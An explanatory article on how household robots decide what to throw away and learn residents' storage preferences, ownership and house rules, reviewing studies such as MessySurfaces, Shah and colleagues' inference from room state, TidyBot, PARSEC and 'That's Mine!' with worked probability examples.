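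Every object comes with five options, each pairing a possible state with an action. For one cup, the options are to leave it (clean and empty), put it on a coaster (full), wash it (dried residue), organise its contents (pens) or throw it away (cracked). A language model wrote the options, and five people looked at the photographs and chose the best option. The majority's choice became the correct answer.

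The table shows how much more accurate the full method was than three reduced versions. Each figure averages two sets of runs, one in which InstructBLIP answered the questions and one in which a person did.

| Compared with a version that | Gain on 308 photographed objects | Gain on 11 objects with a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| asks no questions and takes no close-ups | 27.7% (p < 0.01) | 13.5% |
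| asks plain factual questions, such as the colour of a cup | 5% (not significant) | 13.5% |
| asks its questions but sees only the picture of the whole scene | 6% (not significant) | 18% |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 12.9%, is the mean of the three gains in the middle column, one of which is large and two of which chance could explain. The large gain is the least surprising, because a program that knows only that there is a cup on the desk can't tell whether to wash it or leave it, and almost any information about the cup would help. The two smaller gains relate to the method's own ideas of choosing questions with tidying in mind and taking close-ups. They may well be real, but 308 objects were too few to show it.

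People judged that 35.5% more of the questions could be answered from the close-up the model chose than from the picture of the whole surface. A photograph from the front was nearly as good, at 31%. The better-performing version of InstructBLIP gained little from this, with accuracy on the follow-up questions rising from 52% with the whole scene to 56% with the chosen close-up. Later VLMs are much stronger, so a builder repeating the experiment today would probably lose less at this step.

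The robot test used two surfaces, one with toys and one with items to recycle, send to landfill or keep. Kwon and colleagues designed both so that people would find the right answers obvious. With 11 objects and two sets of answers, a 13.5% gain is about three answers out of 22.

Accuracy on these questions also gives every mistake the same weight. Washing a clean cup lowers the score as much as throwing away a cup that somebody wanted, so a good score doesn't show that a robot can be trusted to throw things away.

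### Where people disagree

The people who chose the correct answers for MessySurfaces agreed with one another 67% of the time. If this means 67% of them picked the most popular option for a typical object, a robot that always chose that option would still go against one person in three. If it means two people chosen at random agreed 67% of the time, the most popular option had at most 82% support, and the robot would go against at least 18% of people. Better cameras and models can't close this gap, because everyone saw the same photographs. Even a person who could look at every angle did worse on the questions than Kwon and colleagues expected.

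Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness among the online workers who did the annotation, but much of it seems to come from different standards. In the published examples, the majority wanted a slightly dusty keyboard and a dusty mouse cleaned but a dusty game controller left as it was. The "correct" answers thus combine the standards of several groups of strangers, and a robot that learned them all would follow a set of preferences that no real household has.

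Kwon and colleagues looked at nine questions on which the program and a person had made the same wrong choice. They asked one participant whether a missing preference could explain each mistake. The participant said yes for eight and supplied the preferences, such as that the length of a candle's burnt wick doesn't matter as long as the candle lights. The researchers used one question to adjust the prompt, then added the preferences to the other seven, and the program's accuracy improved by 86%, or six of the seven. But the participant wrote each preference to explain an answer that was already known, so the result shows that the program can apply a stated preference, which is much easier than finding out what the preference is.

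A robot can therefore rely on common sense when nearly everyone would agree, as with a browning, half-eaten banana. To find out whether a particular family saves cartons for school projects, it has to learn from the household or ask. How sure it must be before throwing such things away depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Two systems from 2026

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes Thea, software that lets a language model run a robot by calling tools such as "navigate", "pick up" and "drop in the bin", one at a time. One published log records a desk clean-up. When nobody is at the desk and objects remain on it, a monitor lists them, including a laptop charging from a power bank and an empty orange-juice bottle. The model first loads a text file of rules for tidying a desk, which covers what to remove, what to keep and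 how to report.

Under these rules, the model classifies only the bottle as rubbish. The laptop, the power bank and anything whose state is uncertain stay where they are. The robot tells the user in a message what it is about to throw away, then drops the bottle in the bin without waiting for a reply.

Leaving uncertain things alone protects the papers but may also leave a lot of rubbish on the desk. The log records no closer look at the uncertain items, and Kwon and colleagues' questions and close-ups could help here. For example, a view from above might change "a carton, state unknown" to "an empty carton".

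The log covers a single episode. The paper reports repeated trials, 20 per method on each of two tasks and 15 on a third, but in those the robot had to carry objects to a basket or table that the task specified. Thea's automatic evaluator correctly judged 93.3% of 90 recorded moments from physical tasks. After the clean-up, it confirmed that the grippers were empty and that no bottle lay outside the bin. It would have given the same result if the user had wanted to keep one of the bottles, because it checks only whether the action worked.

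Wang and colleagues distinguish advice, which the model reads and may weigh, from automatic checks, which it can't skip. The rules for what to keep are only advice, while the main automatic check prevents collisions. A builder worried about the robot throwing away papers could add an automatic check to the bin tool that blocks any drop unless the object belongs to an approved category, such as empty drinks containers.

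*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT Astra to control a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen and builds a three-dimensional copy of it, so that it can remember things outside its view. In one demonstration, a person asks it to gather the coffee bags and throw away "all of the milk and orange juice cartons that have gone bad". In another, the person asks it to bring forgotten medicine and throw out the bad carton. The robot uses its stored pictures to find the right drawer, hands over the medicine and then discards the carton.

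The person making these requests has already decided that spoiled cartons are rubbish, so the robot only has to work out which cartons are spoiled. That can be difficult because a closed carton of sour milk looks the same as a fresh one. A robot could read the printed date, but families differ on whether milk one day past it is rubbish. The project page presents one demonstration of each request, which shows that the system can do the job but not how often it would throw away the wrong carton.

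In larger tests of tidying, researchers often decide in advance which objects are rubbish. *E0.5* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robots, includes a rubbish task in which the researchers set out three to six designated objects and count how many reach the bin. *RoboTidy* (2025) runs 100 trials per task in unseen simulated homes, but when it compares robot controllers, it scores only whether they complete the action, not whether they sort the object correctly.

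Two benchmarks come closer to testing this judgement directly. In the room-tidying task of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the robot has a record of where the household keeps its belongings and how it sorts its waste, and it should leave objects alone if they are already in place. *RobotValues* (2026) gives a VLM a picture of a home, a description of the situation and about seven possible actions, and the VLM must choose one. Its 8,707 decisions include clearing a storage area by moving things into bins for donation or disposal. The VLM doesn't carry out the action, so the benchmark tests its judgement separately from its motor skills.

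### What the state of a room reveals

The state of a home is also evidence of what the people living there care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. She has been walking around the room for some time and would probably have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about it, so the robot can infer from the intact vase that she does.

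Their method turns this into a probability. Let *s*₀ be the state in which the robot finds the room, and let θ be a set of weights that represent how good or bad Alice considers each feature of it, such as a broken vase. Then

P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), summed over every past τ that ends in *s*₀.

For each candidate θ, the program considers the ways Alice could have acted. It assumes, as CLIPS does, that she usually but not always takes the action that serves her best. It adds up the probabilities of the possible histories that would have left the room as it is now, and searches for the θ that makes the present state most probable.

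Suppose Alice would take the route through the vase half the time if she didn't care about it. The chance of an intact vase after five crossings would then be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, compared with close to 100% if she did care. An intact vase is therefore about 32 times as likely if she cares. If the vase stands in a corner she never passes, it survives either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

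The robot acts on the sum of these inferred weights and the weights for its instruction, with a factor λ that sets how much the instruction counts. Shah and colleagues compared this robot with ones that followed the instruction alone, avoided any change to the room, or avoided changes they couldn't undo. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted.

| Test | Instruction only | Avoids any change | Avoids irreversible change | Infers from the room |
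|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if the robot steps on it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction covers it | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction omits it | No | No | No | Yes |
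| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The battery tests are the most relevant to cleaning. One battery was already gone and the train was running, so the program inferred that Alice wanted a running train and didn't mind using up batteries. The robots that avoided change treated using a battery as damage, and in a kitchen they would treat putting an empty carton in the bin the same way.

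In the last test, the robot broke the vase. Alice had never had a reason to go near it, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes. When the program didn't know where she had started, it considered every possible starting point. Some of the routes from those points passed the vase, so the robot avoided it. The longer Alice has been in the room with the vase intact, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it.

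All these tests took place in small grid worlds with rules and features that the researchers had written by hand. A program can't list every possible past of a real kitchen. Instead of listing possible pasts, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses trained networks to simulate a person's actions backwards in time. From a single state, its program reproduced a specific skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, but this is still far from deciding which of someone's papers are rubbish.

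*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) simplifies the idea by treating the present state as a choice people made from all the states they could have brought about. An untrodden carpet, for example, suggests that everyone has taken care to walk around it.

### A squared-off stack of papers

The papers on the resident's table are stacked with their edges aligned. Sheets seldom fall that way by accident, so somebody probably aligned them on purpose. The robot has to estimate how often people do this with papers that matter to them and how often they do it with waste.

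Suppose people square off 60% of the stacks of paper they want to keep and 10% of those they don't. Starting from even odds, neat edges raise the probability that a stack matters to 0.86. The stack has also been on a table that the family clears every day for a week. If they would throw out waste paper 20% of the time and wanted papers 1% of the time each day, the chance that the stack would still be there is 0.21 if it is waste and 0.93 if it isn't. This raises the probability that the papers matter to 0.96. If the stack had been on top of a wardrobe that nobody clears, the probability would have stayed at 0.86.

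These numbers are invented, and one household habit can change them. If a family squares off its old newspapers for recycling, 50% of its waste paper might be neatly stacked instead of 10%, and neat edges alone would then raise the probability that the papers are wanted only from 0.50 to 0.55. With the original figures, a messy pile still has a 31% chance of being wanted, because 40% of wanted papers are untidy.

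The estimate also applies to the whole stack, which may hold thirty supermarket leaflets and one signed form. A close-up shows only the top sheet. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which can't open boxes or move clutter. A robot would have to leaf through the stack or leave all of it, and where it should then put the papers depends on the household's habits.

The resident's past behaviour produced the mess as well as the neat stack, but she has asked the robot to clean the table, so she evidently doesn't want everything to stay as it is. Crumbs left for a week don't mean she wants them there, and the formula can account for this if it includes the effort of each action. Crumbs fall without any effort and wiping them up takes some, so they are likely to be there whatever she wants. Shah and colleagues suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from the conditions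 she wanted to preserve while doing it, such as unbroken vases. Here, that would mean clearing the table while keeping the papers. Shah and colleagues also suggest that, when the inferred wishes and the instruction conflict, it may be better for the robot to tell Alice and ask.

After a few weeks in the home, the robot will have created some of this evidence itself. If it straightened the stack on Monday, the neat edges on Friday are not evidence of what the family wants. A robot that draws conclusions from the state of a room therefore needs to record everything it moves, and should ignore the results of its own work.

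## Learning where a household keeps its things

A robot that has decided to keep a resident's papers still needs to know where they go. One family keeps them on the sideboard and another in a tray in the study, and the papers look the same in both homes. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on teaching robots about people's belongings, counts such habits as personal knowledge about objects, along with who owns them and when people use them. Ownership comes with rules that others can enforce, but where to keep papers is usually a matter of taste, so the robot needs evidence about the household or similar people.

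Researchers have used four kinds of evidence: how other people arrange their homes, how this home already looks, a few examples from the resident, and recordings of someone doing chores.

### Learning from other people's homes

Online shops predict what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers, a technique known as collaborative filtering. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied it to tidying. Homes have different shelves, so their program doesn't learn which shelf the tea belongs on. It predicts how strongly a person wants two objects on the same shelf, from 0 (keep them apart) to 1 (keep them together):

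*r* = μ + *b*ₚ + *b*ᵤ + **s** · **t**

Here μ is the average of all ratings, *b*ₚ is how far people in general rate this pair above or below that average, and *b*ᵤ is how far this user's ratings tend to be above or below it. The last term captures individual taste. **s** and **t** are short lists of numbers, called factors, that describe the pair and the user, and the program multiplies them item by item and adds the results.

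The method learns all these values by minimizing the squared errors on the known ratings, with a penalty on large values so that a few answers don't lead to extreme conclusions. Nobody labels the factors, but people can often interpret them afterwards. The pairs closest to the pair pasta and tomato sauce included pancakes and maple syrup, which suggests that people consider whether they use things together when deciding where to keep them.

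Suppose a resident has tea, coffee and pasta to put on two shelves. The average below is close to the one in Abdo and colleagues' grocery survey, and the other numbers are invented.

| Pair | Average | Pair | Resident | Taste | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | 0.38 | +0.30 | −0.05 | +0.27 | 0.9 |
| Tea and pasta | 0.38 | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.2 |
| Coffee and pasta | 0.38 | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.14 | 0.3 |

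The program then looks for the grouping in which the separated pairs have the lowest total rating. Putting the pasta on its own separates two pairs whose ratings total 0.5. The total is 1.1 for putting the tea on its own and 1.2 for the coffee, so the tea and coffee share a shelf.

When there are too many objects to check every grouping, the program uses an approximation called spectral clustering. In its simplest form, this starts from a matrix with each object's total rating on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's rating elsewhere. The matrix's eigenvectors, the directions in which it only stretches or shrinks a vector, give each object a set of coordinates. In the example, the second eigenvector gives tea 0.45, coffee 0.36 and pasta −0.81, so tea and coffee are close together and pasta is far away. The eigenvalues, which measure the stretching, are 0, 0.74 and 2.06. The largest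 gap is between the second and third, so the program would use two shelves even if six were free.

A resident's preferences can conflict. For example, someone may want pasta next to both rice and tomato sauce but want the rice and sauce apart. When 16 people rated every pair among 11 objects, only five accepted the arrangement that the program made from their own ratings, though on average people moved two objects.

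If nobody has rated an object, the program looks it up in the category trees of online shops. Salt is close to pepper there, so the resident's rating for pepper with coffee helps predict her rating for salt with coffee. This worked for most groceries, but the program couldn't make predictions for bread or candy because it found no rated item similar enough.

To collect the ratings, the researchers asked 1,284 people online whether they would put various pairs of groceries on the same shelf. After learning 12 of a person's answers, the program predicted 65% of the others exactly, compared with 50% for a method that always used the average. Eight questions chosen to cover different kinds of pairs worked about as well as 12 random ones.

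In a trial with a real robot, Abdo and colleagues arranged 15 groceries on shelves as one of their participants had done, then had the robot put away two more. Over 25 runs, it chose the right shelf for 82% of the objects. They also had 15 people finish strangers' partly filled shelves by hand. When two objects were missing, people misplaced 7% of them. When ten were missing, people misplaced 33% and the program misplaced 41%, so even people evidently have to guess a lot when a shelf is only partly filled.

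### Learning from how the home already looks

In the robot trial, the program got its ratings from the shelves instead of from questions, giving 1 to every pair of objects that shared a shelf and 0 to every pair that didn't. In another demonstration, someone moved the coffee from the shelf with the tea to the shelf with the flour, and the program then planned to put the cake mix and the sugar on different shelves. A resident can therefore correct the program by moving things, but a visitor who puts the coffee back in the wrong place can also change its plans.

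To lay a table, a robot has to put the fork on a particular side of the plate, so knowing which shelf each object belongs on isn't enough. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) describes NeatNet, which predicts exact positions. An encoder network compresses the objects in a scene and their positions into a user vector, a short list of numbers meant to represent the taste of the person who arranged it. A decoder network takes this vector and a list of objects and predicts a position for each one. The two networks are trained together to reproduce scenes that people arranged. Because the vector is so short, they have to use it for habits that affect many objects at once, such as laying a table for a left-handed person.

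NeatNet's data came from 75 people who arranged a dining table, a desk and some abstract shapes in a web simulator, and eight of them served as test users. When NeatNet had to place one missing item on a test user's table, it was off by 2.6 cm on average, compared with 10.4 cm for the average position across other users. Test users also rated its versions of their scenes 8.8 out of 10 for tidiness, slightly above the 8.5 they gave their own arrangements. The difference is small for eight people, but plausible, because the network had learned from other users how to line things up and could correct a careless placement.

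When the vector had only two numbers, the researchers could plot each user as a point. Left-handed and right-handed users formed separate clusters, as did people who sorted the abstract shapes by colour and people who sorted them by shape. The researchers could interpret these clusters because they already knew what to look for. A resident who saw her own pair of numbers would learn nothing from them, and Kapelyukh and Johns acknowledge that the vector may not always be interpretable.

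More recent programs describe past arrangements in words. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) presents PARSEC, a dataset for which 72 people each arranged six sets of objects in one piece of furniture, such as a fridge, a pantry or a bathroom cabinet. A program is given five of a person's arrangements and has to complete the sixth.

ContextSortLM learns where a person keeps things in three steps. A language model writes rules for each past arrangement, then merges them into a single record that can list several places for the same kind of object. It then places new objects using both the record and what is already on the shelves. The method put 59% of objects exactly where the person had put them.

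A much smaller program can match that. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, trained a separate tiny network for each person on the same five arrangements. It also scored 59% and ran on an ordinary computer processor. Their full system, APOLLO, uses this network's top choice unless its two most likely places are nearly tied, and then it queries a language model. On PARSEC it queried the language model for 23% of objects and scored 61%. The gain is modest, but the household can keep most decisions, and the data behind them, on a small computer at home.

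### Learning from a few examples

A new robot hasn't seen how a household arranges its things, so its owner may have to give it some examples. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn such examples into a rule. If the user says that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and dark purple shirts and black shirts go in the closet, the model generates the rule "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet." It then applies the rule to other clothes, such as navy socks or a beige shirt.

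They tested this on 96 written scenarios with two examples for each storage place. The model was the newest GPT-3 version they tried and is now mainly of historical interest. It put 91.2% of new objects in the right place when it first wrote a rule from the examples, 78.5% when it went straight from the examples to the placements, and 45.6% when it had no examples and relied on common sense. With rules that people had written, accuracy rose to 97.5%. When the model's own rules went wrong, they tended either to list the examples ("put the yellow shirt and the white socks in the drawer"), which gives no guidance about a beige shirt, or to merge storage places, such as the top and bottom drawers, into "drawers".

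The rule also made objects easier for the robot to classify. To sort a sock, its image classifier only had to tell light-coloured clothing from dark-coloured clothing. The classifier was right about 95.5% of objects when it chose among the categories in the rules, but only 52.3% when it chose among the names of every object in the tests. On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The overhead cameras located 92.5% of the objects, the classifier got 95.5% of those right, and the robot carried out 96.2% of its movements successfully. These rates multiply to 85%. The language model chose the right storage place every time, so every failure came from locating, classifying or handling an object.

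### Learning from recordings of chores

Giving examples is still work for the resident, who might prefer that the robot learn by watching. The robot then has to learn from recordings that come without explanations and each contain many habits at once. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of learning with Preference-based Planning, a benchmark presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2026. It covers 290 preferences in simulated homes, of which 75 concern details of an action (how full to fill a glass), 135 rules for handling and storing things (perishables go in the fridge), and 80 the order of tasks (wipe the surface before putting things on it). A model receives three recordings of one user and then a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a different room.

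The researchers measured how far the model's plan was from the right one by counting the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to correct it. They concentrated on handling rules, where the right plan averages about 16 steps, and task order, where it averages about 36. GPT-5.5 received written logs of the recordings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received video frames.

| | GPT-5.5, handling rules | GPT-5.5, task order | Gemini 3.1 Pro, handling rules | Gemini 3.1 Pro, task order |
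|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans straight from the recordings | 6.07 | 21.92 | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| Writes down the preference, then plans | 2.41 | 12.48 | 4.28 | 12.57 |
| Receives the correct preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 0.16 | 10.24 |

When the models received the correct handling rule, they planned almost perfectly, so nearly all the error came from working out what the user preferred. For task order, however, both models made about ten errors per plan even when they knew the preference. In a separate check, every language model carried out the literal instruction more than 95% of the time. They washed, cut or moved the right apple, but not in the way this user would have wanted.

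The gap between the first two rows is larger than the benefit of writing the preference down, because the prompt for planning straight from the recordings never mentioned preferences. Asking the model to infer the preference without writing it down closed much of the gap, and writing it down brought a further, smaller gain. FISER's separate step for stating a person's intention helped in a similar way.

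The models could also guess many of the preferences without watching anybody. GPT-5.5 named 92% of the handling rules correctly with the recordings and 82% without them, so common sense accounts for most of that score. Its score on task order fell from 78% to 19% without the recordings, so task order is a much better test of whether a model has learned a person's habits. Gemini, working from video, named only 63% of the handling rules and 52% of the task orders even with the recordings.

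### Comparing the methods

The table compares the methods on what a builder would need to know before choosing one.

| Method | What it needs | New objects | New rooms | Can a resident read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Ratings from many people, plus some answers from this resident or a look at her shelves | Uses similar products in shop catalogues | Adapts to the number of shelves but not to what kind they are | She can't read it but can correct it by moving things |
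| NeatNet | Scenes arranged by dozens of people, plus some of hers | Uses the similarity of names | Only scenes that other people arranged in training | She can't easily read it but can rearrange a scene |
| ContextSortLM | Several of her past arrangements | Uses a language model's general knowledge | Needs past arrangements there | She can read the written record and could edit it |
| APOLLO | Several of her past arrangements | Works from a fixed list of objects | Needs new training | Only the language model's part uses words |
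| TidyBot | Two examples per storage place | Applies the rule | Needs new examples, because the rule names the places | She can read and rewrite the rule |
| Preference-based Planning (preference written first) | Three recordings of her chores | Applies the preference | Tested in new rooms, with some loss | She can read and rewrite the preference |

Written rules are the easiest to correct, because a resident can spot "drawers" in a rule and change it to "top drawer". None of these studies had residents correct a robot's rules over time, but the improvement from 91.2% to 97.5% with people's own summaries suggests such corrections would be worthwhile. A robot can also score placements by a few criteria that people can understand and weigh differently. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) reports that this produced arrangements in line with people's preferences when the weights came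 from participants.

Applying learned preferences in a new room is harder than the published results suggest. PARSEC tests programs on furniture they weren't trained on, but each person's past arrangements come from the same piece of furniture the program has to complete. It doesn't test whether a robot that has learned how someone arranges her pantry can arrange her bathroom cabinet. Preference-based Planning does test new rooms. Gemini identified 68% of the task orders when the recordings and the test shared a room, and 52% when the test was in a new room. GPT-5.5, working from text, fell less, from 87% to 78%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models working from video partly tied each preference to the look of the room where they saw it.

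PARSEC is also the only one of these benchmarks on which most of the methods have been tested. The table shows the share of objects that each method put exactly where the person had put them. "New furniture" means a type of layout that was not in the training data.

| Method | Familiar furniture | New furniture |
|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | – | 0.61 |
| ContextSortLM | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without the questions it normally asks users | 0.53 | 0.53 |
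| TidyBot, using one past arrangement | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR, which uses only what is on the shelves now | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NeatNet | 0.28 | – |

The older methods are probably better than these scores suggest. NeatNet learned from 67 people in its original study, but in PARSEC it had only a handful of other people's arrangements for each piece of furniture. Collaborative filtering predicts which things go together, so when the furniture is empty it can't tell whether the tea and coffee belong on the top shelf or the bottom one. Even so, the language-model methods did better without training on any of this data, which matters to a company that can't survey thousands of homes first.

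TidyBot's accuracy fell from 91% to 44% for several reasons. The PARSEC version learned from a single arrangement chosen at random, and the original scenarios followed neat rules that the researchers had written. Ramachandruni and Chernova compared real people's fridges with rule-based ones and found that real people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next. Accuracy in a real home is therefore likely to be closer to PARSEC's figures than to TidyBot's original 91%.

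### When two rules fit the same examples

A rule can fit every example a robot has seen and still be wrong. Suppose a family shows the robot that Sam's navy jumper and black jeans go in the left drawer and Mia's white T-shirt goes in the right one. The robot could equally conclude that dark clothes go on the left and light clothes on the right, or that the left drawer is Sam's and the right one is Mia's. If it adopts the colour rule, it will keep putting Sam's white shirts in Mia's drawer, and it will be confident because the rule fits all three examples.

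More examples help only if the two rules disagree about them.

| Next item | By colour | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's dark grey trousers | Left | Left |
| Sam's white shirt | Right | Left |
| Mia's black leggings | Left | Right |

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 for the colour rule and 0.4 for the owner rule, and assumes that people break their own rules one time in ten. The first three clothes fit both rules equally well, so they don't change these probabilities, and neither would Sam's grey trousers. If the robot then sees Sam's white shirt go in the left drawer, the probability of the owner rule rises to 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 0.86. If Mia's black leggings then go in the right drawer, it rises to 0.98. A robot that may ask one question should ask about the white shirt or the leggings.

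TidyBot would be unlikely to consider the owner rule. Its examples describe items as "yellow shirt" or "black shirt", so the language model learns each item's colour but not its owner. The wording of the examples limits which rules the robot can learn. The model also writes down only one rule, discarding any others that fit equally well. A builder could ask it for two or three different rules, test each against the examples, and keep all that fit until they would put a new item in different places. Recording each item's owner is also worthwhile, because putting a shirt in the wrong person's drawer may break a house rule, not just go against a preference.

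### Several acceptable places, or none

Some things have more than one right place. One person in the PARSEC data kept peanut butter on different shelves at different times, despite preferring it next to the bread. In Abdo and colleagues' grocery survey, 29% of answers about whether two things should share a shelf were "maybe".

If collaborative filtering predicts a rating of 0.5 for storing the tea and the honey together, the resident may not mind either way, or she may have a strong preference that the program can't predict. The robot can put the honey anywhere in the first case but should check with her in the second. To tell the cases apart, it needs the number of her own answers or placements used in the prediction, as well as the rating itself.

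Scoring a robot against a single right answer penalises it unfairly for objects that people keep in more than one place. If someone keeps the peanut butter on one shelf half the time and on another the rest of the time, the best possible guess will match only half the time, although she would accept either shelf. This makes PARSEC's 0.59 look worse than it is. When 108 other people compared the programs' arrangements with a user's past ones, they tolerated most variations and objected mainly to unsuitable things in easy-to-reach places or in places with a special purpose, such as a vegetable drawer. They also ranked the programs differently. On plain, identical shelves, slightly more of them judged the APRICOT version's arrangements a perfect match than ContextSortLM's. On furniture with several types of surface, 61% judged ContextSortLM's a perfect match, compared with 7% for APRICOT's.

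Even when a robot may put the peanut butter in either of two places, it has reason to be consistent, because the resident has to find it again. It can use the more common place by default and switch only for a good reason, for example if the bread has moved.

Some objects don't belong anywhere in the furniture, such as a screwdriver left in the pantry. Collin and Ayub tested whether programs can recognise this, using 900 arrangements that a language model invented for ten types of person, including one who likes every surface crowded. Their small network correctly left out 56% of the objects that didn't belong, compared with 47% for APOLLO and 22% for ContextSortLM. For objects that did belong, the network found the right place 17% of the time, compared with 25% for APOLLO and 30% for ContextSortLM. A robot that never put anything away would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second,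 so the network may have done well on the first partly because it tended not to place objects. All these rates are low, and no real person checked whether people would want the invented arrangements.

### Preferences that change

People may change where they keep things when they buy a new cupboard, have a baby or decide they prefer the mugs on the open shelf. A robot that counts all its evidence equally will adapt slowly to such changes. If it has seen the mugs in the cupboard 20 times and then on the shelf five times, the cupboard still has 80% of the weight. A common remedy is to give older sightings less weight. If each sighting counts for 0.8 times as much as the one after it, the shelf has 67% of the weight.

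The rate of fading is a compromise. With the factor of 0.8, the shelf would overtake the cupboard in the robot's estimate after four sightings, so a guest who leaves the mugs on the shelf for four days could cause the robot to start putting them there. With slower fading, the robot would keep returning the mugs to the cupboard for weeks after the resident started keeping them on the shelf. The resident can correct this by telling the robot where the mugs go, though how much the robot should conclude from such a correction is a separate problem. As with the papers it straightened, the robot shouldn't count mugs that it put back in the cupboard itself.

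The studies described here largely avoid these difficulties because each treats a person's preferences as fixed. Collin and Ayub list two connected problems as future work: changing preferences and homes with several residents. If the mugs are on the shelf one day and in the cupboard the next, one resident may be happy with either place, she may be changing her habits, or two residents may disagree and each keep moving the mugs back. The robot's record of where it saw the mugs would be the same in all three cases unless the robot also recorded who put them there.

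## Learning ownership and house rules

A robot needs to learn who owns what and what the household allows, as well as what residents prefer. Two residents who keep moving the same mugs back to where each wants them may have different tastes. But if one mug is Ana's and she doesn't want anyone else to use it, whoever puts it out for a visitor breaks a rule, and she is entitled to complain.

### How software can store a norm

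Software can store a preference as a score. The robot adds up the scores for each possible place and picks the place with the highest total, so a strong enough reason can outweigh any preference. A norm needs a more detailed record that includes when it applies, the action it concerns, its status (forbidden, permitted or required), any exceptions, and who can waive it. The robot first checks its plans against these records and uses preferences only to choose among the plans that pass.

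| Condition | Action | Status | Exception | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drawing is the child's | Throw it away | Forbidden | None | The child |
| It is after 10 p.m. | Play sound through speakers | Forbidden | An emergency | Everyone who is in bed |
| Someone has used the shared pan | Wash it | Required | It is soaking | The other people who cook |
| Ana is away | Let Ben use her mugs | Permitted | The one she made herself | Ana, who can withdraw it |

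Requiring someone to wash the pan amounts to forbidding them to leave it dirty, and a permission is mainly useful as an exception to a broader ban. The last column stops the next speaker from overriding a rule.

The designer also has to choose a default for actions that no record covers. Permitting them all is simple but risky, because few families would think to forbid a robot from reading their letters. The designer could forbid a few kinds of action by default, such as opening bedroom drawers, and permit the rest.

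Most norms restrict how a robot does a job but don't forbid the job itself. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026), a benchmark of simulated household life, distinguishes house rules from preferences because the rules apply to everyone who meets their conditions. In one example, a resident asks for the news after 10 p.m., when a house rule bans speakers, so the robot should turn on the television muted, with captions.

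### A robot that learns who owns what

Suppose a robot is about to take a mug to the sink when someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) point out in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* that this remark conveys that the mug is Casey's, that the robot shouldn't pick it up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

Their system stores ownership, permissions and general rules separately. A graph links objects to possible owners, with a probability on each link. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people can own things jointly. A list records which actions people have allowed or forbidden on particular objects. The general rules are built from predicates, which are true-or-false properties such as "owned by Ana" or "red". Under the rule "forbid trash if ownedBy any", a robot that is 75% sure a wallet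 belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows of, treats throwing the wallet away as forbidden with probability 0.75. It leaves the wallet alone if 0.75 is above a threshold that the user has set.

The robot can learn a rule from a single instruction. If Ana says "Don't touch my stuff" but has already let the robot move her cups, the program looks for a condition that separates the cups from her other things and uses it to narrow the rule. It never widens an instruction, since someone who meant everybody's belongings would have said so. Tan and colleagues justify both choices with Grice's maxims.

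The program can also work out a rule from examples. It starts with a rule that forbids an action on everything and adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden objects but few of the allowed ones. In a demonstration, a user forbade Baxter, a two-armed robot, to pick up three blocks that had owners and allowed it to pick up one that had none. Baxter then refused to pick up another owned block.

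Tan and colleagues measured this kind of learning in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, where three people owned five each. The table shows how often the learned rules correctly predicted whether an action was allowed. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time.

| | Examples for every block | For half the blocks | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot certain who owns what | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
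| Robot 40–80% certain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

With few examples, the program often predicted well using the wrong rule, much as the family's three items of clothing fitted both a colour rule and an owner rule. A resident can correct this by stating the real rule.

In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, starting with no rules and receiving a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing. The corrections came from a simulated instructor who saw every mistake. At home, a robot that learns this way gets no correction when nobody is watching, and may destroy something.

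### Inferring an owner from a complaint

People often object without saying why. Suppose the robot gives a mug a 0.3 chance of being Ana's and starts to move it, and she tells it to stop. The designer estimates that she would object with probability 0.8 if the mug is hers and 0.05 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule,

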